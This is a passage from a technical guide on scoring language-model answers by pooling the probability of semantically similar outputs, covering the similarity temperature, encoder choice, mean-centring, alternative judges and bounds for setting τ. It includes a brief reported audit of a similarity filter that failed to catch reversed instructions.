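| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
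| 1 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

At τ = 0.2, the score for "pediatrician" matches the hard total of 0.60 only because 0.08 of leakage happens to offset the weight missing from paraphrases that still don't count in full. At τ = 1, more than half of the score for "family doctor" comes from outputs that recommend someone else. Raising τ can never lower a score, because it raises the weight of every output whose cosine is below 1. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same τ, and the choice of τ needs separate evidence.

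### Very small and very large temperatures

As τ approaches 0, the weight of every output with a cosine below 1 goes to 0, because the exponent (cos(a,y) − 1)/τ goes to minus infinity. Outputs with a cosine of exactly 1 keep a weight of 1, so the pooled score becomes the total probability of the outputs that have the same embedding as the answer. This is the same as exact matching if the encoder gives every wording its own embedding. Some encoders ignore capitalization, so "PC" and "pc" would still count as the same answer.

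As τ grows, the exponent approaches 0 for every output and every weight approaches 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so the score also approaches 1 for any answer. At τ = 10, "pediatrician" scores 0.985 and "family doctor" scores 0.981.

The scores stay in a definite order even when they are almost equal. For a small exponent z, exp(z) is approximately 1 + z, so for large τ

S(a) ≈ 1 − (1 − Σ p(y|x) cos(a,y))/τ.

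The ranking then depends only on the average cosine between the answer and the model's outputs, which is 0.853 for "pediatrician" and 0.810 for "family doctor". If all embeddings have length 1, that average equals the dot product a · μ, where μ is the average of the output embeddings weighted by probability. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, of all unit vectors, the one in the direction of μ has the highest average cosine to the outputs. A large τ therefore favours answers near the average of everything the model might say.

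Pooling can score an answer the model never gives above the answers it does give. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5 and their embeddings are at a right angle. A vague third answer, which the model never gives, lies midway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. At τ = 0.2, the vague answer scores 0.23 and the other two score 0.50 each. At τ = 1, the vague answer scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.68 each.

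### The weight as a Gaussian

The weight may look arbitrary, but on vectors of length 1 it is the familiar bell curve. Multiplying out the squared distance between two such vectors gives

‖a − y‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(a · y) = 2 − 2cos(a,y).

So cos(a,y) − 1 = −‖a − y‖²/2, and the weight is

k(a,y) = exp(−‖a − y‖²/(2τ)).

This is a Gaussian with standard deviation √τ, which is about 0.22 at τ = 0.05, scaled to a height of 1 at its centre. "Paediatrician" lies at a distance of √0.06, or 0.24, from "pediatrician", a little over one standard deviation. "Family doctor" lies at 0.77, about three and a half standard deviations away, so it contributes almost nothing.

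Statisticians use the same curve for data on a sphere and call it the von Mises–Fisher distribution. Its density is proportional to exp(κ cos), where κ sets how tightly the data cluster around a central direction. *Rate-optimal and computationally efficient nonparametric estimation on the circle and the sphere* (2025) says κ plays the role of one over the variance, which agrees with τ = 1/κ.

The link also connects the pooled score to kernel density estimation, which turns scattered data points into a smooth density by placing a small bump on every point and adding the bumps up. In the pooled score, each output contributes a bump centred on its embedding, with a height equal to its probability, and S(a) is the total height at the answer. According to *Kernel Smoothing, Mean Shift, and Their Learning Theory with Directional Data* (2020), the width of the bumps is critical for density estimates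 on a sphere, while their exact shape matters less. This suggests that τ, which sets the width, deserves more attention than the choice of an exponential. The analogy is loose, though, because a model's outputs may fall into a few tight groups instead of forming a smooth cloud.

The pooled score leaves out the factor that makes the area under each bump equal to 1 in a true density. With 768-number embeddings and a variance of 0.05 in each dimension, that factor would give a Gaussian a peak of about 10¹⁹³, which is useless as a score. Qiu and Miikkulainen drop the corresponding factor from their measure because it changes with the number of dimensions and would make scores from different encoders incomparable. Without it, their scores stay between 0 and 1.

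They use a different weighting function, (1 + cos)/2, which gives 1 to equivalent answers, ½ to unrelated ones and 0 to contradictory ones. An answer unrelated to anything the model says would therefore still score 0.5. In the pooled score at τ = 0.05, by contrast, an output whose cosine with the answer is 0 has a weight of about two in a billion.

### Sharing outputs among listed answers

Pooled scores of different answers need not add up to 1. At τ = 0.05, "pediatrician" and "family doctor" have scores that add up to 0.76, partly because much of the probability of "paediatrician" and "children's doctor" counts towards neither. At τ = 1 the total is 1.71, because most outputs count heavily towards both. Adding more answers also raises the total. "Paediatrician" scores at least 0.34 at τ = 0.05, so including it brings the total at that setting to at least 1.10. Each spelling's score includes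 part of the other's probability.

Sometimes a tester needs figures that do add up to 1, for example to turn free-text replies into a forecast over a fixed set of outcomes. The program can then divide each output among the listed answers in proportion to their similarity weights:

Q(a) = Σ p(y|x) · k(a,y) / Σ_b k(b,y),

where the inner sum runs over every listed answer b. The fraction is a softmax, the same operation that turns a language model's raw token scores into probabilities, with cosines in place of the scores and τ in place of the sampling temperature. For every output the shares add up to 1, so the totals Q(a) do too.

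*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* uses a similar method. It computes each response's similarity to the centre of every cluster, normalises these similarities across the clusters and adds up the resulting shares. The aim is to avoid overstating certainty near cluster boundaries.

In the medical example, with "pediatrician" and "family doctor" as the list and τ = 0.05, the shares are 0.59 and 0.41. "Children's doctor" gives 83% of its probability to "pediatrician", while the pooled score counted only 9%, because sharing depends on which listed answer is closer, not on how close it is. As τ approaches 0, all of each output's probability goes to its nearest listed answer, which gives shares of 0.60 and 0.40, whereas the pooled score approaches exact matching.

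Sharing divides every output among the listed answers, even if it supports none of them. The 0.05 from "surgeon" is split between two answers that it doesn't support, with most going to "family doctor". The shares would still add up to 1 if the model had talked about something else entirely, a problem that Guo and colleagues also found in rescaled multiple-choice probabilities. One remedy is to add a "none of these" entry with a fixed cosine to every output. With that cosine set at 0.75, 94% of the 0.05 from "surgeon" goes to "none of these", and the totals become 0.57 for "pediatrician", 0.37 for "family doctor" and 0.06 for "none of these".

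The other drawback is that the result depends on the list of answers. If "pediatrician" appears twice, the two copies split its share and get 0.31 each, so "family doctor" wins with 0.39. Duplicates bring back the competition between wordings that pooling was meant to remove, so each listed answer should have a distinct meaning.

The pooled score has neither problem, because S(a) doesn't depend on the other answers on the list. It suits questions about a single answer, such as how strongly a model favours a reference answer, or whether that preference is stronger after further training. Sharing suits a fixed list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers nearly all of the model's output. Hard pooling is still better when it is clear which answers are equivalent and the tester needs the actual probability of each meaning.

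### The same sum in ecology

Ecologists use the same sum to measure biodiversity. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, start with the proportion pⱼ of each species in a community and a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of species. They then compute

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

the expected similarity between a member of species i and an individual picked at random. They call this the ordinariness of the species. With wordings in place of species and output probabilities in place of proportions, it is the pooled score. Their simplest recipe for turning a distance d into a similarity, exp(−ud), gives exactly the weight k(a,y) when d is 1 − cos(a,y) and u is 1/τ.

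Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, point out that the mathematics applies to any objects sorted into types, not just living things. *GAIT* (2019) uses it in machine learning. Leinster and Cobbold note that a species' ordinariness is at least as large as its own proportion, and that the ordinariness values of all species usually add up to more than 1. Both facts also hold for pooled scores.

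A reference answer can have a high pooled score even if the model almost never uses its exact wording, as long as the model often says something close to it. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives a similar example of thorny bushes, which seem more ordinary the more of them a region contains, even if they belong to a rare species. Leinster and Roff (2019), in *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, extend the definition of ordinariness to every point of a space, including points with zero probability, so a tester can also score an answer that the model never gives.

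Leinster shows that merging two species with the same similarities to everything leaves the diversity of the community unchanged. This property is the most useful one for scoring answers, and the pooled score has a corresponding property. A model can't raise or lower the score of a meaning by spreading its probability over wordings with the same embedding. If the probability p of one wording is split between two such wordings, so that p = q + r, the term p · k in the sum becomes q · k + r · k, which is the same number.

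Real paraphrases rarely have identical embeddings, so the score also has to work for embeddings that are only close. Leinster and Cobbold imagine a community of three species with proportions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, in which biologists reclassify the last species as two species with proportions of 0.3 each. If the new species count as completely different, the ordinariness of each is 0.30, half of the original 0.60. If their similarity is 0.9, the ordinariness of each is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, close to the original 0.60.

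How well pooling protects an answer's score from changes in wording depends on τ. The two spellings of "pediatrician" have an assumed cosine of 0.97, but at τ = 0.05 their similarity weight is only 0.55. If the model switched entirely to the American spelling, the score for "pediatrician" would rise from 0.41 to 0.49 with no change in meaning.

### Voting and expected utility

Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, arrived at the sum through voting theory. A language model's probabilities resemble an election in which each voter names one favourite. Similar candidates split the vote, so a candidate with no close rival can win without broad support. In range voting, each voter instead gives every candidate a mark from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins. Borgeaud and Emerson treat each output as a voter, weighted by its probability,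 that marks each candidate by how similar the two are. A candidate's weighted total is its pooled score. Adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' totals, so it can't split the vote.

They tested this on image captions, using the cosine between averages of the model's internal states as one of their similarities. With 100 candidate captions per image, the cosine version scored 28.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with captions written by people. Picking the most probable caption scored at most 27.2. A similarity based on a version of BLEU scored 29.2, but it had the advantage of resembling the measure used to grade the results.

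Some of their similarities are deliberately asymmetric. One is the fraction of the voting sentence's words that also appear in the candidate. When "a dog" is the voting sentence and "a black dog" is the candidate, the similarity is 1, but with the roles swapped it is only two thirds. This rewards informative captions. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if "a laptop" counts 60% towards "a computer", then "a computer" counts 60% towards "a laptop". A tester who wants specific answers to count towards general ones, but not the reverse, needs another weight.

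Range voting is closely related to minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method for choosing which output to show. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) defines a candidate's risk as its expected error when the correct answer is drawn from the model's own distribution. The method picks the candidate with the lowest risk or, in the terms of *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), the highest expected utility. If k(a,y) is the utility of answering a when y is correct, the expected utility is S(a). Exact matching is the simplest case. It covers self-consistency, the common practice of sampling several solutions and taking the most frequent final answer, according to *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025).

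Evidence that minimum Bayes risk decoding picks good outputs supports the pooled score only as a way to rank answers. The decoding picks the output with the highest utility, so adding 1 to every utility or halving them all would not change its choice. Either change would alter the value of S(a), however, so the evidence does not support a tester who reads 0.41 as a degree of confidence.

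## Choosing the sentence encoder and what to embed

A pooled score treats two texts as having the same meaning to the extent that the encoder gives them a high cosine, so changing the encoder can change the score even when the model's outputs stay the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. It was 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 with BGE, another encoder trained for sentence similarity. It was 0.92 with DeBERTa, a language model without such training, whose token vectors they averaged. At τ = 0.05, a cosine of 0.92 gives a similarity weight of about 0.2, so an answer's score would include about a fifth of the probability of almost anything else the model says.

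Lowering τ can compensate for cosines that are all too high, but not for cosines in the wrong order. The similarity weight rises with the cosine, so a wrong answer with a higher cosine than a correct paraphrase gets more weight at every τ.

### Pairs that encoders get wrong

Negating a sentence, or replacing one word with its opposite, changes little of its wording, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a filter in an AI agent system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. With a cosine threshold of 0.60, it caught none of 56 altered instructions. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and the cosine was 0.96. In a pooled score at τ = 0.05, the dangerous instruction would count 46% towards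 the safe one.

Long sentences make this worse, because one changed word is a smaller part of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the encoder SONAR gave a cosine of 0.96 between a long sentence about grant funding and a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98.

Such examples can make encoders seem less sensitive to meaning than they are. In Frias's naturally written test pairs, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful rewrites shared only 6%. Across nine encoder configurations and two tasks, every reversal had a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite in 13 of the 18 combinations, an AUROC of 0. When both kinds of pair shared about 72% of their words, the two best encoders, BGE and mxbai, distinguished paraphrases from reversals with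 an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The audited system's own encoder stayed near 0.5, which is chance level, in a similar comparison across high and low overlap. These sets are small, with ten pairs of each kind per task.

A good encoder can separate "withhold the drug" from "administer the drug" if paraphrases of the same answer share as much wording as these two opposites do. But if the language model also outputs "they shouldn't be given it", even a good encoder may place that reply further from "withhold the drug" than it places "administer the drug".

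The audited filter did worse on changed quantities and weakened requirements than on negation. Its AUROC on the two sets was 0.43 and 0.44 for negated instructions, 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities, and 0 and 0.13 for "must" weakened to "should". In the last two cases, the altered instructions nearly always had higher cosine similarities than the faithful rewrites.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether encoders capture numbers in a fixed sentence frame. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than the same sentence with 5%. Across 1,000 questions in 18 number formats, 13 encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%. The best result was 74%, for NV-Embed-v2 on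 numbers such as 0.8. The average on four-digit numbers was exactly 50%, which is a bad sign for how encoders handle years, although the test left out questions about dates. This task is harder than pooling answers, because the encoder has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while pooling only requires it to keep 20% and 5% apart.

*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) adds cases from mathematics. The answers 52, 53 and 54 may lie close together in embedding space, and so may x + 1 and x + 2, though at most one in each group is right. The same problem can arise with names. "Anna gave Tom the key" and "Maria gave Tom the key" share four of their six distinct words, but they are different answers to the question "Who gave Tom the key?"

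Encoders also make the opposite error of giving low similarity to texts that mean the same thing. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model paraphrase nine English sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, then measured how well five encoders' cosine similarities still matched the ratings. On a 100-point scale, the rank correlation fell by 3.9 points on average and by 10.5 on one set. Larger encoders weren't clearly more robust. The Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points and the one with 8 billion lost 5.0, though the larger one still scored higher. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since a language model rated their similarity to the originals at 4.3 out of 5.

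*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains all-mpnet-base-v2 further on examples of negation and hedging, and compares the result with two earlier encoders trained on negation data. Such an encoder is worth testing if a task often depends on "not" or "might", but it may still confuse numbers or names.

### The question, the reply and the answer

A short answer may mean little without its question. "Eight" could be a time, a price or a number of children. The simplest remedy is to put the question in front of both texts before embedding them, but this also gives right and wrong answers more words in common. "Computer" and "printer" share no words, but with "What did Maya buy at the electronics shop?" in front of each, the two texts share eight of ten distinct words. Since Frias found that cosines closely track shared words, adding the question probably raises all the cosines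 and narrows the gap between those for right and wrong answers.

Rewriting an answer as a short statement adds context with fewer shared words than including the question. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions such as who gave an object to whom, expanding a bare name into a full sentence. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes the question when measuring how much a single word matters to an answer, but leaves it out when comparing whole answers. A reasonable default is to embed answers alone if they make sense alone, and otherwise to turn them all into statements of the same form.

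The next choice is whether to embed the full reply or only an answer extracted from it. Chat models often include an explanation, which can influence the embedding more than the answer does. Length can also affect the cosine directly. Liu and Shu embedded the first 10 words of 20,000 Reddit comments, then the first 150 words of the same comments. The average cosine between comments rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with all-mpnet-base-v2. With an encoder like BGE, long replies may therefore score as similar partly because they are long.

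When replies have a definite final answer, the program can extract that answer and embed it alone. Shi and colleagues extract the boxed expression from a mathematical solution, the option letter from a multiple-choice reply and the short answer from a factual one. The program should still use p(y|x), the probability of the full reply, and use the extracted answer only to compute the similarity weight. Two different solutions that end in 54 then both count towards 54. Summaries and advice rarely have one final answer, so the program has to embed the whole text.

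### Subtracting the average embedding

High cosines between unrelated texts come from a component that all of an encoder's embeddings share. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated this component, μ, by averaging the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the five encoders they compared most closely, the length of μ ranged from 0.19 for MiniLM-L6 to 0.85 for e5-large-instruct. When embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between two random texts is the square of μ's length, which is about 0.04 for MiniLM-L6 and 0.72 for e5-large-instruct.

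Mean-centring subtracts the mean embedding μ from every embedding and rescales the results to length 1. Take a = (0.96, 0.28), y = (0.96, −0.28) and μ = (0.96, 0). The cosine between a and y is 0.84. Subtracting μ leaves (0, 0.28) and (0, −0.28), which point in opposite directions, so the cosine becomes −1. A variant removes only the component of each embedding along μ, which gives the same result in this example.

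The rescaling is essential because subtraction alone moves both points by the same amount, which leaves the distance between them and the Gaussian similarity weight unchanged. But rescaling also magnifies the small differences that remain, as the jump from 0.84 to −1 shows. Liu and Shu used data from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes people's stories more alike, and found that centring with rescaling can reverse a genuine effect.

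The measured benefits are small. Ren and colleagues found that removing the part along μ raised the average score on a large set of benchmark tasks by 0.62 points for e5-large-instruct and 0.23 for BGE, and lowered it by 0.05 for MiniLM-L6. Whitening, a stronger correction that evens out the spread in every direction, lowered the scores of all five encoders by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

For pooling, embeddings are best left uncentred if the encoder already gives unrelated texts low cosines. If a tester does centre them, μ should come from a large and varied collection of texts and stay fixed. Subtracting an average over one question's outputs would remove the meaning that most of them share. The average cosine also varies with the collection. Figures from Ren and colleagues imply an average of 0.35 for BGE on Wikipedia sentences, while Liu and Shu measured 0.52 on Reddit.

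Another option is to replace the cosine with a different similarity measure. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 measures on 19 encoders. The cosine was best for encoders whose embeddings vary evenly in all directions, a group that includes most encoders trained for similarity. For encoders whose embeddings were dominated by a few directions, measures based on the rank order of the vector's entries did about 20% better than the cosine on average.

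### Joint readers, entailment models and word overlap

An encoder processes each text separately, while a reranker, a network that search engines use to reorder results, processes both together and gives them a single relevance score. Aguirre and colleagues used both to judge whether a model's replies were right or wrong, and compared the judgments with human labels. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right replies and on wrong ones. The best reranker reached 0.956 and the best encoder 0.847. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, the reranker scored 0.942 and the encoder 0.842. But two other rerankers scored only 0.829 and 0.816, so processing both texts together doesn't guarantee a better result.

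A reranker takes more compute than a sentence encoder because it has to process every pair of texts separately. Its score also isn't a cosine, so a tester would have to rescale it to give identical texts a weight of 1, and choose a new τ.

Entailment models also take both texts as input, and they test more directly whether the texts mean the same thing. On short answers, Kuhn and colleagues found theirs right more than 90% of the time. Longer answers are harder: Duan and colleagues checked an entailment model's judgements by hand on 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens, and considered about 36.7% of the judgements undesirable. They checked only the entailment model, so the result doesn't show that embeddings would have done better.

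Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, tested one uncertainty measure with three kinds of similarity. They sampled ten replies to each prompt from the small model Phi-3-mini and computed its uncertainty from how similar the replies were to each other. They measured similarity with embeddings from a seven-billion-parameter encoder, with an entailment model, or with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The table shows how well each version identified the worst outputs, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

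| Task | How the study graded the outputs | Embeddings | Entailment | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Summarization | ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summarization | BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Word overlap did better than sentence embeddings on summarization and roughly matched them on translation. The comparison unfairly favored overlap when ROUGE-L also graded the outputs, but overlap's lead on summaries was even larger under BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. Overlap may work well on summaries because summaries of the same text tend to reuse its words. The experiment tested rankings of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that overlap is better at judging whether two particular replies mean the same thing.

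Word overlap is less suited to short answers, since "PC" and "computer" have no words in common, but it is still worth including in a comparison. *SMILE* (Kendre, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic grades with human ones on 225 replies to questions about texts, images and videos. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the reply gave a correlation of 0.59 with the human grades, while the cosine between reply and reference gave an average correlation of 0.45.

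A language model can also act as the judge. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, gave a judge model the reference answers and the reply, but not the question, and asked whether the meanings matched. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the expected answer exactly on 85.2% of their questions. Its score rose to 92.8 when the judge gave partial or full credit for rewordings. One reply that failed exact matching was "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan"; the reference was "a round trip through all sites in Milan". Judging thousands of outputs this way is expensive, but a judge model could help label a small set of test pairs.

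### Three repairs

SMILE, the method from Kendre and colleagues, deals with short references and long replies. A small language model rewrites each reference in the style of a reply. For the question "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?" and the reference "8", it writes "The conversion rate of an event is 8". The method then computes two scores:

- The sentence score is the cosine between the reply and the rewritten reference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
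- The keyword score is the average of two numbers. The first is 1 if the original reference appears in the reply and 0 if not. The second is the highest similarity between the reference and any short run of words in the reply.

SMILE's final score weights the sentence score at 30% and the keyword score at 70%. It correlated with human grades at 0.79, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.78 with the same rewritten references. Rewriting the references contributed little, because SMILE reached 0.76 with the originals. According to the paper's discussion, the keyword score is the stronger of the two, which would mean it correlated at 0.78 on its own and the sentence score at 0.42, but the labels in the paper's table suggest the reverse.

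Rewriting the reference can make plain cosine scores agree less with human grades. Over nine sets of questions, the average correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.36. On two sets about texts, it fell from 0.35 to 0.04 and from 0.66 to 0.20. It rose from −0.16 to 0.54 on a set of yes-or-no questions about images, where a reference that is just "yes" resembles hardly any full reply. A rewritten reference shares its sentence frame with wrong replies as well as right ones. Kendre and colleagues mention a reply that scored too high even though it contradicted the reference about whether an image contained a bowl. Each set had only 25 replies, so the figures for individual sets are rough.

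A-VERT, from Aguirre and colleagues, compares each reply with a group of correct targets and a group of wrong ones, and assigns it to the group containing the most similar target. Both groups also include versions phrased like a chat reply, such as "Therefore, the answer is" followed by the target. If the question is who gave Tom the key, the wrong group contains the same sentence as the correct group, but with every other name. The shared wording raises the similarity to both groups, so its effect largely cancels out and no threshold is necessary. The accuracies of 0.956 and 0.847 above come from this method, and the added phrasings improved the results every time.

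In a pooled score, the same idea means dividing each output's weight among a list of answers that includes the likely wrong ones. It has the same trouble with replies that fit none of the listed answers. Listing plausible wrong answers is also easy when the answers are names in a story but hard for an open question.

SAGE, from Shi and colleagues, adds a check on the final answer. It multiplies the Gaussian similarity between the embeddings of two replies by 1 if their extracted answers are equivalent and by 0.8 if they aren't. Depending on the task, the check compares option letters directly, converts numbers to a standard form, or tests mathematical expressions for equality. If two solutions ending in 52 and 53 have an embedding similarity of 0.95, SAGE lowers it to 0.76.

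Shi and colleagues used the result to train small models to state how uncertain they are, then measured the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the reliability of the answers, where higher is better. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.57 with SAGE and −0.01 with embedding similarity alone. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it was 0.62 with SAGE and 0.27 with embedding similarity, but on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 the two were nearly the same, at 0.46 and 0.45.

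A factor of 0.8 removes only a fifth of a wrong answer's weight. Shi and colleagues chose it because a factor of 0 made the trained model report no uncertainty on the mathematics problems. That reason doesn't apply to a tester who computes the score without training on it. When the check is reliable, as with option letters or plain numbers, a factor of 0 eliminates the leakage between different answers. When the extraction often fails, a higher factor makes sense because it limits the damage from wrongly separating equivalent answers.

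### Choosing an encoder on labelled pairs

An encoder's errors depend on how a language model's right and wrong answers differ on a particular task, so general benchmarks aren't enough to choose an encoder. A tester can measure these errors with a few hundred pairs of answers from the task.

1. Sample outputs from the model for several dozen real questions. Pair them up and have two people label each pair as the same answer or a different one, with the question in view. Disagreements show where the task itself needs a clearer rule, for example on whether "a laptop" counts as "a computer".
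2. Sort the pairs by label and by word overlap, following the design Frias used. This gives four groups: same answer in similar words, same answer in different words, different answer in similar words, and different answer in different words. Fill the gaps by hand, changing a number, date or name, or adding a "not". Aim for at least 50 pairs per group. With ten, Frias's best AUROC of 0.90 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.
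3. Pick two or three encoders, and add a reranker, an entailment model and plain word overlap for comparison. Try each with the forms of text that suit the task, such as the bare answer, a short statement and the full reply.
4. Compute the AUROC for telling same from different among pairs with similar overlap. This shows whether the encoder registers the difference in meaning at all.
5. Compute it again for the hardest comparison, between same answers in different words and different answers in similar words. If the result is below 0.5, wrong answers usually count for more than paraphrases, and no τ will fix that. Use an answer check, a list of wrong answers or a reranker instead.
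6. Confirm the winner on new questions, with pairs that somebody else wrote. Frias fitted a rule that combined the cosine with word overlap, then tested it on two other sets of pairs. It scored 0.75 on one and 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate writing session without access to the earlier pairs. Guessing gives 0.5. An entailment model's AUROC showed a similar drop, from 0.83 to 0.53.
7. Record the encoder's exact version, any instruction placed before the text, the form of text and any centring, and keep them fixed. Changing any of these shifts the cosines, and τ then needs setting again.

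## Setting the similarity temperature

For a given encoder, the similarity temperature τ determines how much each output counts. If τ is too low, paraphrases hardly count and the score depends on the model's choice of words. If it is too high, wrong answers count as well. Sometimes no value of τ avoids both problems, and a short calculation shows when.

### How far wording can move the score

Let P be the probability of the answer's meaning, which is the total probability of the answer a and all its synonyms. Suppose every synonym has a similarity weight of at least 1 − ε, and every output with a different meaning has a weight of at most δ. No weight exceeds 1, so the synonyms contribute between (1 − ε)P and P to the pooled score. The other outputs have a total probability of 1 − P, so they contribute between 0 and δ(1 − P). Adding the two parts gives

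(1 − ε)P ≤ S(a) ≤ P + δ(1 − P).

In the shop example, P for the computer is 0.50 if none of the remaining replies mean a computer. With ε = δ = 0.1, the pooled score lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

The same reasoning bounds the effect of wording. If the model moves probability from one synonym to another, P stays the same and only the synonyms' contribution to S(a) can change. That contribution stays between (1 − ε)P and P, so S(a) changes by at most εP. In the shop example, this limit is 0.05, even if the model switches entirely from "computer" to "PC".

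The bound also gives a condition for ranking two answers correctly. Let the meaning of a have probability P_a and the meaning of b a lower probability P_b. The score of a is at least (1 − ε)P_a, and the score of b is at most P_b + δ(1 − P_b). The pooled score must therefore put a first if

(1 − ε)P_a > P_b + δ(1 − P_b).

With ε = δ = 0.1, the computer scores at least 0.45 and the printer at most 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.388, so the computer ranks higher. If the printer's probability were 0.40, its score could reach 0.46, which is above 0.45, and the condition would fail.

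The ranking can still be right when the condition fails, because the bound assumes the worst case, with all the probability on the furthest synonym and the closest wrong answer. An exact version uses averages, weighted by probability:

S(a) = P × (average weight of the synonyms) + (1 − P) × (average weight of the other outputs).

For "pediatrician" at τ = 0.1, the averages are 0.78 and 0.05, so the score is 0.60 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.49. "Family doctor" scores 0.39. "Pediatrician" leads at every τ above about 0.023, although "children's doctor" gets little weight at the lower end of that range. The averages depend on how often the model uses each wording, so a tester can't reuse them for another model, but can reuse the bound as long as the weights stay within the same limits.

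### The range for τ

The limits on the weights translate into limits on τ. Let c_s be the lowest cosine of any synonym with the answer, and c_d the highest cosine of any output with a different meaning. The synonym's weight, exp((c_s − 1)/τ), is at least 1 − ε if

τ ≥ (1 − c_s)/ln(1/(1 − ε)),

and the other output's weight is at most δ if

τ ≤ (1 − c_d)/ln(1/δ).

Suppose the lowest synonym cosine is 0.98 and the highest cosine of a wrong answer is 0.50. With ε = δ = 0.1, τ must be between 0.02/0.105 = 0.19 and 0.50/2.30 = 0.22.

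Such a range exists only if wrong answers lie much further away than synonyms. With ε = δ = 0.1, the distance 1 − cos must be at least 22 times as large for the closest wrong answer as for the furthest synonym. Raising ε to 0.3 lowers the required ratio to about 6.5.

In the medical example, no τ gives "children's doctor" a weight of 0.70 while holding "family doctor" to 0.10. The distance 1 − cos from "pediatrician" is 0.12 for "children's doctor" and 0.30 for "family doctor", which is only 2.5 times as large. Giving "children's doctor" a weight of 0.70 requires a τ of about 0.34, and "family doctor" then has a weight of 0.41. Holding "family doctor" to 0.10 requires a τ of at most 0.13.

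| τ | Weight of "children's doctor" | Weight of "family doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The wrong answer's weight always equals the synonym's weight raised to the power r, where r = (1 − c_d)/(1 − c_s). In this example r is 2.5, so a synonym weight of 0.70 gives the wrong answer a weight of 0.70^2.5, or about 0.41. Changing τ changes both weights but not r, which depends only on the cosines.

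All the answers share one τ, so the hardest pair sets the limit. "Children's doctor" is also a wrong answer when the correct one is "family doctor", and the cosine between them is 0.80. Including that pair lowers r to 0.20/0.12, or about 1.7.

The cosines in this example are assumed, but real ones can pose the same problem. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 50 paraphrases of each of 30 premises, and all-mpnet-base-v2 embedded them. Among pairs of paraphrases of the same premise, 5% had a cosine below 0.8124. Giving the other 95% a weight of at least 0.9 requires a τ of 1.78, but that also gives an unrelated text with a cosine of 0 a weight of 0.57. If a weight of 0.5 is enough for the paraphrases, τ can be lowered to 0.27. The unrelated text then has a weight of only 0.02, but a wrong answer with a cosine of 0.70 still has a weight of 0.33.

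*Is This Your Final Answer?* discards redundant texts using a cut-off of 0.8124, which lets through about 5% of paraphrases. The paper concludes that at most 5% of the texts it keeps are paraphrases of each other, but this doesn't follow, because that share also depends on how many paraphrases there were to begin with. Setting τ from paraphrases alone has a similar flaw, because their cosines give no information about the wrong answers.

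If the range is empty, the best remedy is to improve the cosines, with another encoder or another form of text. A tester can also replace the exponential with a curve that drops more steeply between synonyms and wrong answers. One option is the sigmoid

1/(1 + exp(−α(cos − m))),

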